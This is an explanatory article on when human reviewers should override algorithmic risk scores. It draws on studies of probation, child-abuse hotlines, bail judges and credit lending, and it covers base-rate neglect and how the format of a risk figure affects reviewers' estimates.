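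The downward overrides are puzzling if the Georgia estimate is correct. If closer supervision prevents arrests, lighter supervision should lead to more of them, but apparently it didn't. Supervision may matter less than the upward overrides suggest, or officers may have chosen people who were safer than their scores indicated, and there is some sign of this in the 175 federal cases.

### Records from Canada and Ohio

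*An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory–Ontario Revision* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) covers records on 40,539 people. Staff overrode the score in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides were upward. The override rate varied with gender, race and type of offence. The adjusted risk levels generally predicted reoffending worse than the original ones. Because the study also included people whose scores were not overridden, it could have detected a benefit if staff had correctly identified a group that was riskier than its scores indicated.

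McCafferty (2017), in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, studied 11,008 young people in Ohio. The original levels again predicted better, but according to Cohen and colleagues the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak reassurance about the overrides, because staff changed the level of only 7% of the young people, and even poor overrides of so few cases would barely change the AUC. McCafferty also warns that too much supervision can make a young person more likely to offend.

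*Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) covers a sample of 3,646 Canadians on probation or released from custody. Assessors overrode the LS/CMI for 237 of them, moving 144 down and 93 up. The AUC among these people fell even though most of the overrides were downward. So the loss of accuracy elsewhere can't come only from a habit of moving people up, though 237 cases is a small sample. Guay and Parent also found that upward and downward overrides had different results, which is a good reason to report the two separately.

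A 2016 study of Canadian youths, reviewed by Cohen and colleagues, found that assessors overrode the score for 74% of those with sexual offences and 42% of the others, so overrides were not reserved for exceptional cases. Every override raised the assessed risk, and predictions of violent, non-violent and sexual reoffending all became less accurate.

Canada's federal prisons also rate how likely a person is to return successfully to the community. In the Government of Canada's *Reintegration potential ratings*, 91% of overrides made the rating more pessimistic. For most of the people affected, the original rating better matched their later behaviour, including disciplinary charges in prison and loss of conditional release. Staff influence both outcomes. If they were quicker to punish people with poor ratings, the overrides would look more accurate than they were, yet the original ratings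 still did better.

Some of these researchers have a stake in the scores. Wormith received royalties from sales of the LS/CMI. Cohen and Lowenkamp work for the office that runs the PCRA, and Lowenkamp was the lead author of the study that reported the tool's construction. Powell has a different interest, as a director at the Georgia agency whose officers made the overrides.

Cohen and colleagues still advise against banning overrides. Officers who can't change a risk level might change their ratings of individual items until the formula produces the risk level they want, or supervise low-risk people more closely than the level requires. Either would be harder to detect than a recorded override. Cohen and colleagues recommend using overrides sparingly, and note that nobody has worked out the best rate.

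### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20 for each report, based on the chance that a child in the family will enter care or be the subject of another report. If the score for entering care is 18 or more, workers investigate by default and need a supervisor's approval not to.

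The county later discovered that the software had fed some wrong values into the formula, often zeros, so workers had seen wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with those a correct calculation would have given.

Workers often went against the faulty scores. Among families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The agency offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low, and to 15% of the other investigated families.

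Scores that were too high caused more trouble. Workers investigated 66% of all cases in which the screen showed the default, and still investigated 57% of those in which a correct score would not have triggered it. Below the top of the scale, workers treated families with inflated scores much like families with correct scores.

The workers could get these results without noticing the fault. They heard the call themselves and could open the county records that supplied the software's inputs. A worker who gives some weight to her own reading of those records will tend to investigate families whose correct score is high, whatever score the software displays. The workers also took the tool into account. Among cases whose correct score called for the default, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards.

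This is good evidence that reviewers with their own source of information can limit the damage from a broken score. It doesn't show that they can improve on a working one, because the study mainly measures how well workers' decisions agree with the score the software should have produced. The offers of services are a separate check, but they cover only the families whom workers chose to investigate.

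The workers in this study had also learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people hired later, who have never had to rely on the records alone, might not do as well.

### Bail judges who beat the algorithm

Judges override risk scores often. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on courts and concludes that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds little evidence on when overrides help. The most detailed study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020.

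Bail is a convenient test because the law gives these judges one aim, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. The algorithm recommends detaining the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest risk scores for a new arrest and releasing the rest. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, so downward overrides were nearly as common as upward ones.

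Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, so Angelova and colleagues compared judges with different release rates. The court assigns judges by shift, which is close to random, so each judge sees similar defendants. Some judges release about 70% of them and others more than 95%. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. At that rate, an estimated 14.7% of defendants would commit misconduct.

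They repeated this for defendants below each possible score cutoff to estimate how much misconduct there would be if the algorithm released any given share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm *at that judge's own release rate*. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but agrees with its ranking will match it exactly, so the comparison measures skill at prediction, not strictness.

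The judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate that was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been at the same release rates. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the defendants they released, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants. The defendants they detained were therefore safer on average than those they released.

The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% did worse than random choice would have. The other 10% did better, though that share is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. It was about 5% when the researchers compared the judges with a more sophisticated algorithm. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

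Angelova and colleagues compared stronger and weaker judges to find out how they differed. The stronger group contained every judge with more than about a one-in-ten chance of beating the algorithm, and as a group their decisions led to 1.5 points less misconduct by defendants than the algorithm's. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges did, and for defendants with similar scores and records. The two groups did not differ significantly in experience, gender, race, politics or legal training, but former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

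The two groups used information outside the score differently. Judges had a short report on each defendant and usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They gave too little weight to warnings that do predict it, such as a pretrial officer's note that the defendant was a threat to others.

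The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' release rate hardly changed after such cases.

Part of the stronger judges' advantage may not come from better prediction. They were more likely to order pretrial supervision (by 12.8 points) and drug or alcohol conditions (by 9.3 points), while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If the supervision and treatment worked, the people the stronger judges released would have behaved better than equally risky people released by other judges. The supervision objection applies here too, but here it could make the human reviewers look better at prediction than they are.

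Public pressure doesn't seem to improve judges' use of the score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, and suggests that it partly protects judges from blame for being lenient.

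### Why these reviewers did better

The hotline workers could look up information that was almost certain to be useful, because the fault had removed facts from the score that the designers had chosen because they predicted harm. Federal probation officers mostly cited facts that the score had already counted, so they had much less to add.

The hotline also had a limit that probation lacks. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the score, probably because it had no capacity for more. A worker who wanted to investigate one more family in effect had to judge whether that case was worse than the others. A probation officer can raise one person's level without lowering anyone else's, so thousands of separate cautious decisions can raise levels across a whole caseload.

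Neither explanation fully accounts for the bail judges' results. They all had the same kind of report and overrode the algorithm in both directions, but most still did worse than the algorithm. The more successful judges seem to have been better at ignoring facts that feel important but predict little. Angelova and colleagues suggest that training could teach other judges which outside facts matter, such as a defendant's finances when setting money bail, but they did not test this.

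A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the score would struggle to identify them. Judges' override rates and careers are of little help, except that former police officers had weaker results. Judges' past results are more useful but take a long time to accumulate. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the study's estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably who had done better than the algorithm.

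## What reviewers know about base rates, and what telling them changes

Federal probation officers tended to raise people's risk levels further than later arrests justified, possibly because they overestimated how often people under supervision reoffend.

A reviewer can go wrong about the base rate in three ways. She may not know it, she may know it but set it aside after reading the file, or she may know a correct figure for a different group of people, outcome or period. Printing a base rate on the assessment form solves only the first problem, and it can do harm if the rate is for the wrong group.

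### Guesses about how common the outcome is

The public greatly overestimates sexual reoffending. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* cites research in which 75% to 80% of laypeople believed that sexual offenders will reoffend, and a meta-analysis that found a reoffending rate of about 11.5%. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the first is the share of laypeople who hold a belief and the second is the share of offenders who reoffend. In *Impact of base rate information on estimated risk of recidivism*, Takahashi (2024) asked 400 adults in Japan to estimate the reoffending rate of sexual offenders after release from prison. Those who weren't told the base rate gave an average estimate of 54.4%, when the actual national rate was 17.0%.

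There is little evidence on how professionals who predict violence use base rates. Quinsey (1996), in *Improving decision accuracy where base rates matter*, wrote that they seem insensitive to changes in the base rate of violent reoffending when they make real predictions, as laypeople do in simulations. Clinicians may be ignoring the base rate or may never have known it. Quinsey, who helped develop the VRAG, concluded that better formulas would improve accuracy more than better clinicians would.

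Researchers have studied doctors more closely. The limbic's *Doctors overestimate disease likelihood in common clinical scenarios* describes a survey of 553 American doctors, nurses and physician assistants, who overestimated the probability of disease in four patient scenarios. The researchers who ran the survey named poor knowledge of base rates as one source of such errors.

Rottman, Prochaska and Deaño (2016), in *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses*, asked 68 residents (doctors in specialist training) at the University of Chicago how common 24 diseases were on their own general medicine wards, then compared the answers with the hospital's records. The residents had a fair idea of which diseases were common, and their estimates had an average correlation of about 0.6 with the records, but some estimates were far off. Their average estimate for appendicitis was 0.57%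 of patients, compared with 0.10% in the records, and for acute viral hepatitis it was 0.53%, compared with 3.9%. Third-year residents agreed with one another more than first-year residents did, but their estimates were no more accurate.

The residents also judged how likely 27 diagnoses were, spread across five invented patients. For 21 of the diagnoses, residents who thought the disease was more common also tended to think it more likely in the patient. They evidently used their beliefs about base rates, but only slightly. The published results imply that if one resident thought a disease was ten times as common as another resident did, the first would rate it only about 10% more likely on average across the 27 diagnoses (11% instead of 10%, for example). Careless answers would shrink this figure, so the residents may have used their beliefs more than it suggests.

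### Base-rate neglect and its critics

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give base rates too little weight. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) demonstrated it in *On the Psychology of Prediction* with an experiment that researchers have argued about ever since. They told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. The participants read five descriptions, supposedly picked at random, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. Kahneman and Tversky gave another 86 people the same descriptions but told them there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers.

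Before reading a description, the odds that a man is an engineer are 30 to 70 in the first group and 70 to 30 in the second. Each description has the same likelihood ratio in both groups, so by Bayes' rule the final odds should differ by a factor of (70/30) / (30/70), or 5.44, whatever the description contains. If people in the first group gave a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, people in the second should have given him about 84%. The average estimates were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

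The participants did understand the base rate. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man picked at random and gave no description, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. But when they read that a man called Dick was 30, married, able and well liked, both groups ignored the base rate and gave him a 50% chance of being an engineer, even though the description was written to reveal nothing about his profession. Probation files and medical records also contain many facts that don't help predict the outcome.

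In the same paper, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly student with a taste for science fiction, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them. More than 95% ranked computer science as more likely than the combined field of humanities and education, although other participants estimated that the combined field had nearly three times as many students. The rankings closely followed how similar Tom seemed to a typical student in each field. The graduate students relied on the sketch even though they had little faith in the personality tests behind it.

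Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had oversold these results. He read the literature as showing that people almost always use base rates to some extent, and that even the gap between 50% and 55% is too large to be due to chance. People use base rates more when they have learned them from experience, when the problem can be stated in frequencies, and when the base rate is reliable compared with the other evidence. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), a reply to Koehler, accepts much of this but suggests that he overstated the case.

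Later work supports the view that base-rate neglect depends on the task. *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect* (Stengard, Juslin and colleagues, 2022) points out that almost all the evidence comes from problems with extreme values. In an experiment with 48 people and 12 scenarios, Kopp found that participants relied heavily on base rates in artificial problems about drawing from urns, but neglected them in more lifelike problems, such as identifying a taxi, which are more similar to reviewing a person's file.

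Koehler also objected that ignoring a base rate is harmless when other information already includes it. A well-calibrated score, for example, already reflects the base rate. If 25% of people with a given score have the outcome, a reviewer who accepts that figure doesn't need the base rate as well. She needs it when the score comes without a probability, or with a probability estimated in another population.

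*Presentation and Content* (Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank, 1988) raised a different objection to the engineer and lawyer problem. The base rate applies only if someone really drew the descriptions at random, so participants' answers depend on whether they picture a random draw. This matters for overrides because the files a reviewer sees are almost never a random draw from the population.

Gigerenzer (1991) then argued that a change in presentation can make such errors disappear. The best-known change is to use natural frequencies, which are counts of people instead of percentages. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) gives the standard example of breast cancer screening, where 1% of women have cancer, a mammogram detects 80% of cancers, and 90% of healthy women test negative. Many people, including doctors, think a woman who tests positive has an 80% chance of having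 cancer. In counts, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do 99 of the 990 healthy women. So 8 of the 107 women with positive tests have cancer, or about 7%. The arithmetic is the same, but counts make the large number of false positives hard to overlook.

### The rate among flagged cases

A reviewer who uses a base rate properly can still start with the wrong estimate if the rate is for a different outcome. Davis and Sorensen (2013), in *Using Base Rates and Correlational Data to Supplement Clinical Risk Assessments*, studied 1,962 people in prison for capital murder. Of these, 15.4% had committed a potentially violent breach of prison rules, 4.6% an assault, and 1.2% an assault that caused injury. A reviewer who is told that 15% are violent and uses that figure to judge whether a prisoner is likely to injure a guard will start with an estimate about 13 times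 too high.

The most common mismatch is probably between the base rate in the whole population and the base rate among cases sent for review. In the invented example of 1,000 people, a reviewer who sees only flagged files should start from 25%, but the figure in the agency's annual report will be 10%.

Suppose the cutoff for closer supervision is a risk of 20%. If a reviewer assumes a starting risk of 10% for the people in her pile, she will think they are all below the cutoff before she sees any reassuring evidence. If she starts from 25%, then to move someone below the cutoff she needs a fact at least 1.3 times as common among people who will not have the outcome as among those who will. Starting from 10% could lead her to reverse nearly every flag, including the correct ones.

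A reviewer can safely start from a risk of 10% if she counts the flag as evidence, which brings her to 25%. But if she starts from 25%, which already accounts for the flag, and then treats the flag as a further sign of danger, she applies its likelihood ratio of 3 a second time. This raises the odds from 1:3 to 1:1 and wrongly puts the risk at 50%.

The rate among flagged cases also changes when the agency moves its cutoff. If a lower cutoff flags 80 of the 100 people who will have the outcome and 400 of the 900 who will not, the rate among flagged cases falls to 80 in 480, or 17%. The population rate is still 10%, so a reviewer who tracks only that figure would not notice the change. The rate among the cases a reviewer sees may differ again if colleagues settle the clear cases and pass on the doubtful ones. The most useful figure is the rate among cases that reached the reviewer in the same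 way and with similar scores.

A tool built on data from the wrong population can also lead reviewers away from a base rate they know. Von Felten and colleagues tested this with 46 laypeople in the UK. They explained in words that colds are extremely common, influenza is common and dengue fever is very rare in Europe. Each participant then diagnosed 120 invented patients from vague symptoms, before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. Half the suggestions came from an AI trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the rest from a version whose training cases were about 90% dengue. The researchers chose the suggestions so that both versions were right half the time.

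At the start, people chose dengue less often than a cold, so they were taking some account of its rarity. After they saw a suggestion from the dengue-heavy AI, their odds of choosing dengue over a cold were twice what the other effects in the researchers' statistical model would predict. Over the trials, participants who used this AI also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its suggestion. Yet they did not trust it much. When they were wrong and it was right, they switched to its answer 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced version.

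The participants may not have been neglecting the base rate. With the balanced AI, the three diseases were about equally common among the patients they saw, so anyone who kept assuming a cold would often have been wrong. The stated rates described Europe, not the cases in the experiment. Similarly, a reviewer of flagged files whose estimates move away from the population rate may be adjusting correctly to her caseload. Or she may be picking up the errors of a score built on a high-risk sample, and she can't tell which from her own impressions.

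### Why experience seldom teaches the rate

Feedback can correct a wrong idea of the base rate, but even good feedback works slowly. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) told participants that 15% of cases were positive and that a test was right 80% of the time. A case that tests positive therefore has a 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or 41%, chance of being positive. More than half of the participants first gave answers that ignored the base rate entirely. The average answer fell only from 64% in the first round to 54% after 200 rounds, even though participants learned after every round whether the case was positive and could review all earlier results.

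Another group did the same task without knowing the base rate or the test's accuracy, relying on feedback alone. After 200 rounds, their average answer was 46%, closer to the correct one. The people who knew the figures seem to have been too sure of their first answers to learn. When participants could stop looking at feedback, only half of those with the figures chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those without them.

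Two simple changes helped. The final average fell to 43% when the researchers told people after the first round that their answer was wrong, and to 44% when the researchers showed them a running table of how often a positive test had been correct. An agency could similarly give its reviewers the share of flagged people who went on to have the outcome, instead of a base rate and an accuracy figure to combine themselves.

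Most reviewers get much worse feedback than this. It comes late, since an officer who overrides a score today must wait two years for a 24-month arrest record, and by then someone else may supervise the person. It is also incomplete. An arrest produces a phone call or a report, but two years without an arrest produces neither, so failures are easier to remember than successes.

Officers also see too few cases to estimate a base rate precisely. Suppose an officer does follow 50 similar people for two years and three of them reoffend. Her observed rate is 6%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 17%, so she can't tell a base rate of 6% from one of 15%. That difference can decide whether a piece of evidence justifies an override. Her agency can distinguish the two rates by pooling thousands of records.

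Finally, a reviewer gets feedback only on the cases that reach her. If she has worked only on flagged files, she might believe that a quarter of the whole population has the outcome. If her manager asks her to check people whom the score did not flag, her starting estimate will be about five times too high.

A field experiment shows how strongly the choice of cases for feedback can affect judgement. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports contests on a medical crowdsourcing platform in which 290 people looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. In every contest, two-thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of those showed cancerous cells. For the other third, participants were given the correct answer after their judgement. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of these feedback images in some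 contests and 50% in others.

When 20% of the images people got feedback on showed cancerous cells, they missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the other images and raised false alarms for 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When the share was 50%, they missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms, although cancer was no more common in the images they were judging. A caseworker who learns the truth only about appealed or audited cases may similarly pick up the base rate among those cases.

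Knowing the rate does not prevent such misses. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier laboratory study in which students knew that only 10% of the images in a block showed cancerous cells. The students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous images. The researchers treat this as a bias, but part of it may be a sensible use of the base rate. When cancer is rare, a doubtful image is more likely to be harmless, so someone trying to maximise correct answers should call it healthy. Doing so becomes a mistake when a miss does more harm than a false alarm, as it usually does in cancer screening.

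*Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* describes research in which people tend to overestimate the probability of a rare event when asked to estimate it, but act as if the event were rarer than it is when they make repeated decisions from experience. The same reviewer might therefore overstate the risk of reoffending on a form and still approve the two-hundredth harmless-looking file without checking it.

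Some evidence suggests that experience helps. Araujo, Chabris and Meyer (2025), in *The Effect of On-the-Job Experience on Base-Rate Neglect*, compared medical workers, who routinely deal with diagnostic tests, with other professionals. More experienced medical workers were less likely to ignore base rates completely, gave more accurate estimates and responded more when the base rate changed. The other professionals showed no such differences by experience. Base-rate neglect was still common at every level of experience. Doctors can often check a suspicious result with a second test within days, but probation officers have no comparable check.

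### How the format changes an estimate

Agencies also have to choose how to express risk. For *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, and 409 replied. The clinicians read summaries of patients hospitalized with mental disorders and judged how likely each was to harm someone within six months of discharge.

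Clinicians gave lower estimates of a patient's risk of violence when the response scale offered more choices among small probabilities, and training in making such judgements did not remove this effect. They also gave lower estimates when asked how many similar patients out of a given number would be violent than when asked for a probability. The estimates a hospital collects therefore depend partly on how its questionnaire is designed.

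Clinicians judged a patient to be riskier when they read that, say, 20 out of every 100 similar patients harm someone than when they read that he had a 20% chance of doing so. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to the frightening images of victims that the first version evokes. Natural frequencies such as "20 out of 100" make Bayes' rule easier to apply, but for violence they may also make reviewers more inclined to raise a risk level.

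People can misread numbers, but leaving them out is also risky. According to *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication*, many users prefer labels such as "high risk", but professionals interpret the same label very differently. In an experiment with jurors, described in Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, people who learned only that a defendant was a "medium" risk, or only what treatment he needed, severely overestimated his likelihood of violence. Someone who doesn't know the base rate has to rely on her own beliefs to put a number on "medium".

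A numerical score can displace some of those beliefs. In *He seems odd*, 427 mock jurors gave higher estimates of sexual reoffending when the description included unattractive details unrelated to risk. The difference was no longer significant after they read an estimate from the Static-99R. But in *Risk in the eye of the beholder*, a doctoral thesis on a series of such studies, Kamorowski found that mistaken beliefs about how often sexual offenders reoffend still influenced mock jurors who had the score.

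### From better estimates to better overrides

Takahashi's experiment gives the clearest measure of how much stating a base rate can change estimates. Participants who were not told the base rate gave an average estimate of 54.4%, which was 37.4 percentage points above the actual rate. Those who were told it averaged 33.8%, reducing the overestimate by 20.6 points, or just over half. Participants who had more punitive attitudes to crime or were more confident in their answers gave higher estimates.

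Some of the remaining excess may not be an error, since a participant who also counted unreported offences could reasonably answer above 17%. But that can't explain why the two groups differed so much, and most participants without the information were probably guessing.

The participants were members of the public, not trained assessors. *Base Rate Information Improves Risk Estimation of Laypeople and Experts* (2026) extends the finding to experts, which makes it more relevant to overrides. But it concerns estimates of risk, and an estimate can improve a lot without changing a decision. A reviewer whose estimate falls from 54% to 34% will still put the person above a 20% cutoff, though she will no longer think he is more likely than not to reoffend.

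Two experiments measured effects on decisions. In *Communicating Violence Risk Information to Forensic Decisionmakers*, Hilton, Harris and colleagues (2005) gave 60 experienced forensic clinicians case histories of a higher-risk and a lower-risk patient and asked what level of security each needed. The clinicians distinguished most clearly between the patients when they also had a statement of the likelihood of violence. Without such information they tended to be cautious, and some declined to decide.

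This shows that clinicians will use a probability if someone gives them one. But the study counted decisions as "better" when they matched the patients' actuarial risk, which meant agreeing with the score. An override is useful only when the score is wrong, and the experiment could not show whether the clinicians would recognise such a case. They also received a likelihood for each patient, not a base rate. If that likelihood came from an unsuitable population, as the VRAG's printed probabilities did in Zurich, clinicians who followed it would repeat its error.

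*Fairness, objectivity, and probability* describes an experiment in which adding examples of base rates and visual aids to numerical information did not change how risky jurors thought the defendant was. Jurors who had only a label greatly overestimated his risk, but decisions about his sentence and release did not differ between the groups. The jurors mostly followed the expert's opinion, whereas a reviewer with the power to override is supposed to question it.

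No published experiment appears to have given the right base rate to some reviewers but not others and compared how well their overrides matched later outcomes. The case for telling reviewers the base rate therefore rests on the arithmetic and on studies of estimates. Telling them is still reasonable, since an agency can easily produce the figure from its own records. But an agency that does so should not assume that overrides have improved until it has compared the original and adjusted risk levels with later outcomes.

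## Overrides of credit score cutoffs in lending

A lender can calculate its cutoff from the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose it gains 6 when a borrower repays and loses 54 when one defaults. If the probability of default is p, the expected profit on a loan is 6(1 − p) − 54p, or 6 − 60p. This is zero when p is 10%, so the lender should approve applicants below 10% and refuse those above it.

The 10% default rate applies to applicants at the cutoff, who are the riskiest the lender accepts. Most of its borrowers are safer, so the default rate across all its loans might be only 3%. A loan officer who starts from 3% when she considers an applicant at the cutoff is using the base rate for the wrong group.

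To convert a credit score into a probability of default, the lender also needs a table of the default rate at each score. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), which the US deposit insurer wrote for its bank examiners, calls this an odds chart. Credit bureaus supply charts, but the manual warns that a bank's own customers may default at quite different rates. In its example, the bureau's chart predicts 1 bad account in 20 at a given score, but the bank gets 5 in 20. With the gains and losses above, the bank would expect to make 3 on each such loan but would actually lose 9.

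### Low-side and high-side overrides

A low-side override (a downward override in the terms used so far) approves an applicant whose score is below the cutoff. A high-side override (an upward override) refuses an applicant whose score is above it.

The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance from the US regulator of national banks, groups overrides by reason into policy, informational and intuitive overrides. Informational overrides use facts the score lacks, such as large deposits at the bank or good collateral. Intuitive overrides are based on "gut feeling". Only informational overrides clearly satisfy the first premise of the argument for overrides, that the reviewer knows something relevant that the score does not include.

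The OCC tells banks to set a maximum override rate, count overrides of each type and measure how the resulting loans perform. It accepts that a reasonable rate depends on the product. It also wants banks to watch the rate for signs that the score is missing something important.

The FDIC's manual is stricter in tone. If a score predicts losses well, FDIC examiners should expect banks to use overrides "with considerable caution", and a high volume of overrides "is equivalent to having no cut-off score". Examiners check the number and type of overrides, whether managers read the reports, and whether overrides have affected loan quality. The FDIC accepts a temporary rise in overrides when a bank adopts a new scoring system that its staff do not trust yet.

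### The applicants a lender never hears about again

A bank can track how overrides perform only for the loans it makes. The table compares two hypothetical groups of 100 overrides with the same total cost to the bank.

| | 100 low-side overrides | 100 high-side overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 15 | 5 |
| Applicants who would repay | 85 | 95 |
| Cost to the bank | 300 lost on the loans | 300 of profit given up |
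| What the bank can observe | 85 repaid, 15 defaulted | Nothing |

The bank's reports will show that the low-side overrides lost money. The high-side overrides will seem to have cost nothing, so a manager who relies on the reports will restrict only the low-side overrides.

An officer's own experience is just as one-sided. When she approves someone because of a reassuring fact and the borrower defaults, she learns that the fact was a poor guide. But if she refuses someone because of a worrying fact, she never finds out whether they would have repaid, so she can't tell whether the fact mattered. The weaker bail judges detained people for having no telephone number, which predicted little, and a loan officer with a similar habit could keep it for her whole career.

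Overrides also make the score harder to evaluate, as the FDIC warns. Suppose 200 applicants have the same score, just below the cutoff, and an officer approves the 20 she likes best. If one of them defaults, the recorded default rate at that score is 5%. That figure describes only the 20 she chose, and the other 180 might have defaulted at a much higher rate. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) calls this the selective labels problem and suggests that lenders with data on refused applicants can reduce it by reweighting.

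A lender could also collect the missing outcomes, and test whether an officer's doubts are well founded, by approving a random few of the applicants the officer wants to refuse. This should be fairly cheap for high-side overrides, because the score predicts a profit on those loans. If the predicted default risk is 5%, the lender expects to gain 3 per loan, and it loses money only if the officer is right.

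### A recession with an unchanged cutoff

The right cutoff can change even when the bank's prices stay the same. In an example from the OCC, a bank used to have 60 good accounts for every bad one at a score of 200, and now has 30. The odds have halved at every other score too, so the score still ranks people as well as before.

If the same thing happens to the lender with the 10% cutoff, its old odds chart will understate everyone's risk.

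| Default probability on the old chart | Expected profit per loan | Actual default probability | Actual profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.2 | 5.8% | 2.5 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 9.5% | 0.3 |
| 8% | 1.2 | 14.8% | −2.9 |
| 10% | 0 | 18.2% | −4.9 |
| 12% | −1.2 | 21.4% | −6.9 |

The lender now loses money on everyone the old chart puts between about 5.3% and 10%, all of whom still pass.

A reviewer who relies on the old chart will make the losses worse. Suppose the chart lists an applicant's risk of default as 12%, just too high for approval. The officer knows he has steady savings, which are 1.5 times as common among people who repay as among people who default. She lowers his risk to 8.3% and approves him, expecting a small profit. Her evidence is sound and she weighs it correctly, but the 12% she started from is out of date. His actual risk is 15.4%, even with the savings taken into account,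 and the bank can expect to lose 3.2. To justify the loan, the savings would have to be about 2.5 times as common among people who repay.

A reviewer who overrides a cutoff may not learn for a long time whether the decision was right. According to the OCC, it can take 18 to 24 months before a bank can tell how creditworthy its new borrowers were. The FDIC adds that in hard times people may pay their secured debts first, which leaves credit card lenders among the last to be paid. A model built on data from years of economic growth does not reflect this behavior.

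The bank can raise its cutoff, or correct the chart for the new default rate with the formula given earlier. But a rise in defaults doesn't always call for a correction. The OCC also describes banks that mailed credit offers to people within a range of scores and lost far more than planned because people with weaker scores accepted more often than people with stronger ones. Borrowers at each score still defaulted about as often as predicted, so the chart was still right, and an officer who doubled every applicant's estimated risk would refuse good applicants. She needs the recent default rate for people with similar scores, since a doubling of overall defaults is of limited use in judging an applicant.

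### An upper bound on the override rate

A downturn can also make a score worse at ranking borrowers by risk, which would leave more errors for reviewers to correct. In *Bounds for rating override rates*, Tasche (2012) asks how many overrides a bank should expect with a model of a given quality. He studies the ratings that banks give to companies and other banks. A model proposes a grade, and credit experts confirm or change it. The override rate is the share of proposed grades they change.

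Tasche treats an override as the correction of a wrong rating. If experts could identify every wrong rating, the override rate would equal the share of ratings that are wrong, which he calls the natural error rate. Since they can't, the override rate should be lower. If it is higher, either the experts are changing correct ratings or the model makes more errors than the bank believes, and both problems need attention. An override rate below the natural error rate is harder to interpret, because the experts may be missing errors or the model may be better than expected.

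To count the wrong ratings, he merges the grades into two, safe and risky, and compares them with what happened. A defaulter rated safe is an error, and so is a survivor rated risky. The dividing line comes from the same calculation as the break-even cutoff:

risky if the default probability > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed default)

With costs of 6 and 54, the line is at 10%. Tasche chooses costs that put it at the portfolio's average default rate, which roughly suits a lender whose interest charges just cover its expected losses. With p now standing for that average rate:

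natural error rate = p × (share of defaulters rated safe) + (1 − p) × (share of survivors rated risky)

The result depends mainly on how well the model separates the two groups. If the scores of defaulters and survivors follow bell curves of equal width, the formula reduces to:

natural error rate = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Tasche measures discrimination by the accuracy ratio, which is twice the AUC minus 1.

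| AUC | Accuracy ratio | Upper bound on the override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | 43% |
| 0.70 | 40% | 36% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 28% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 18% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 12% |

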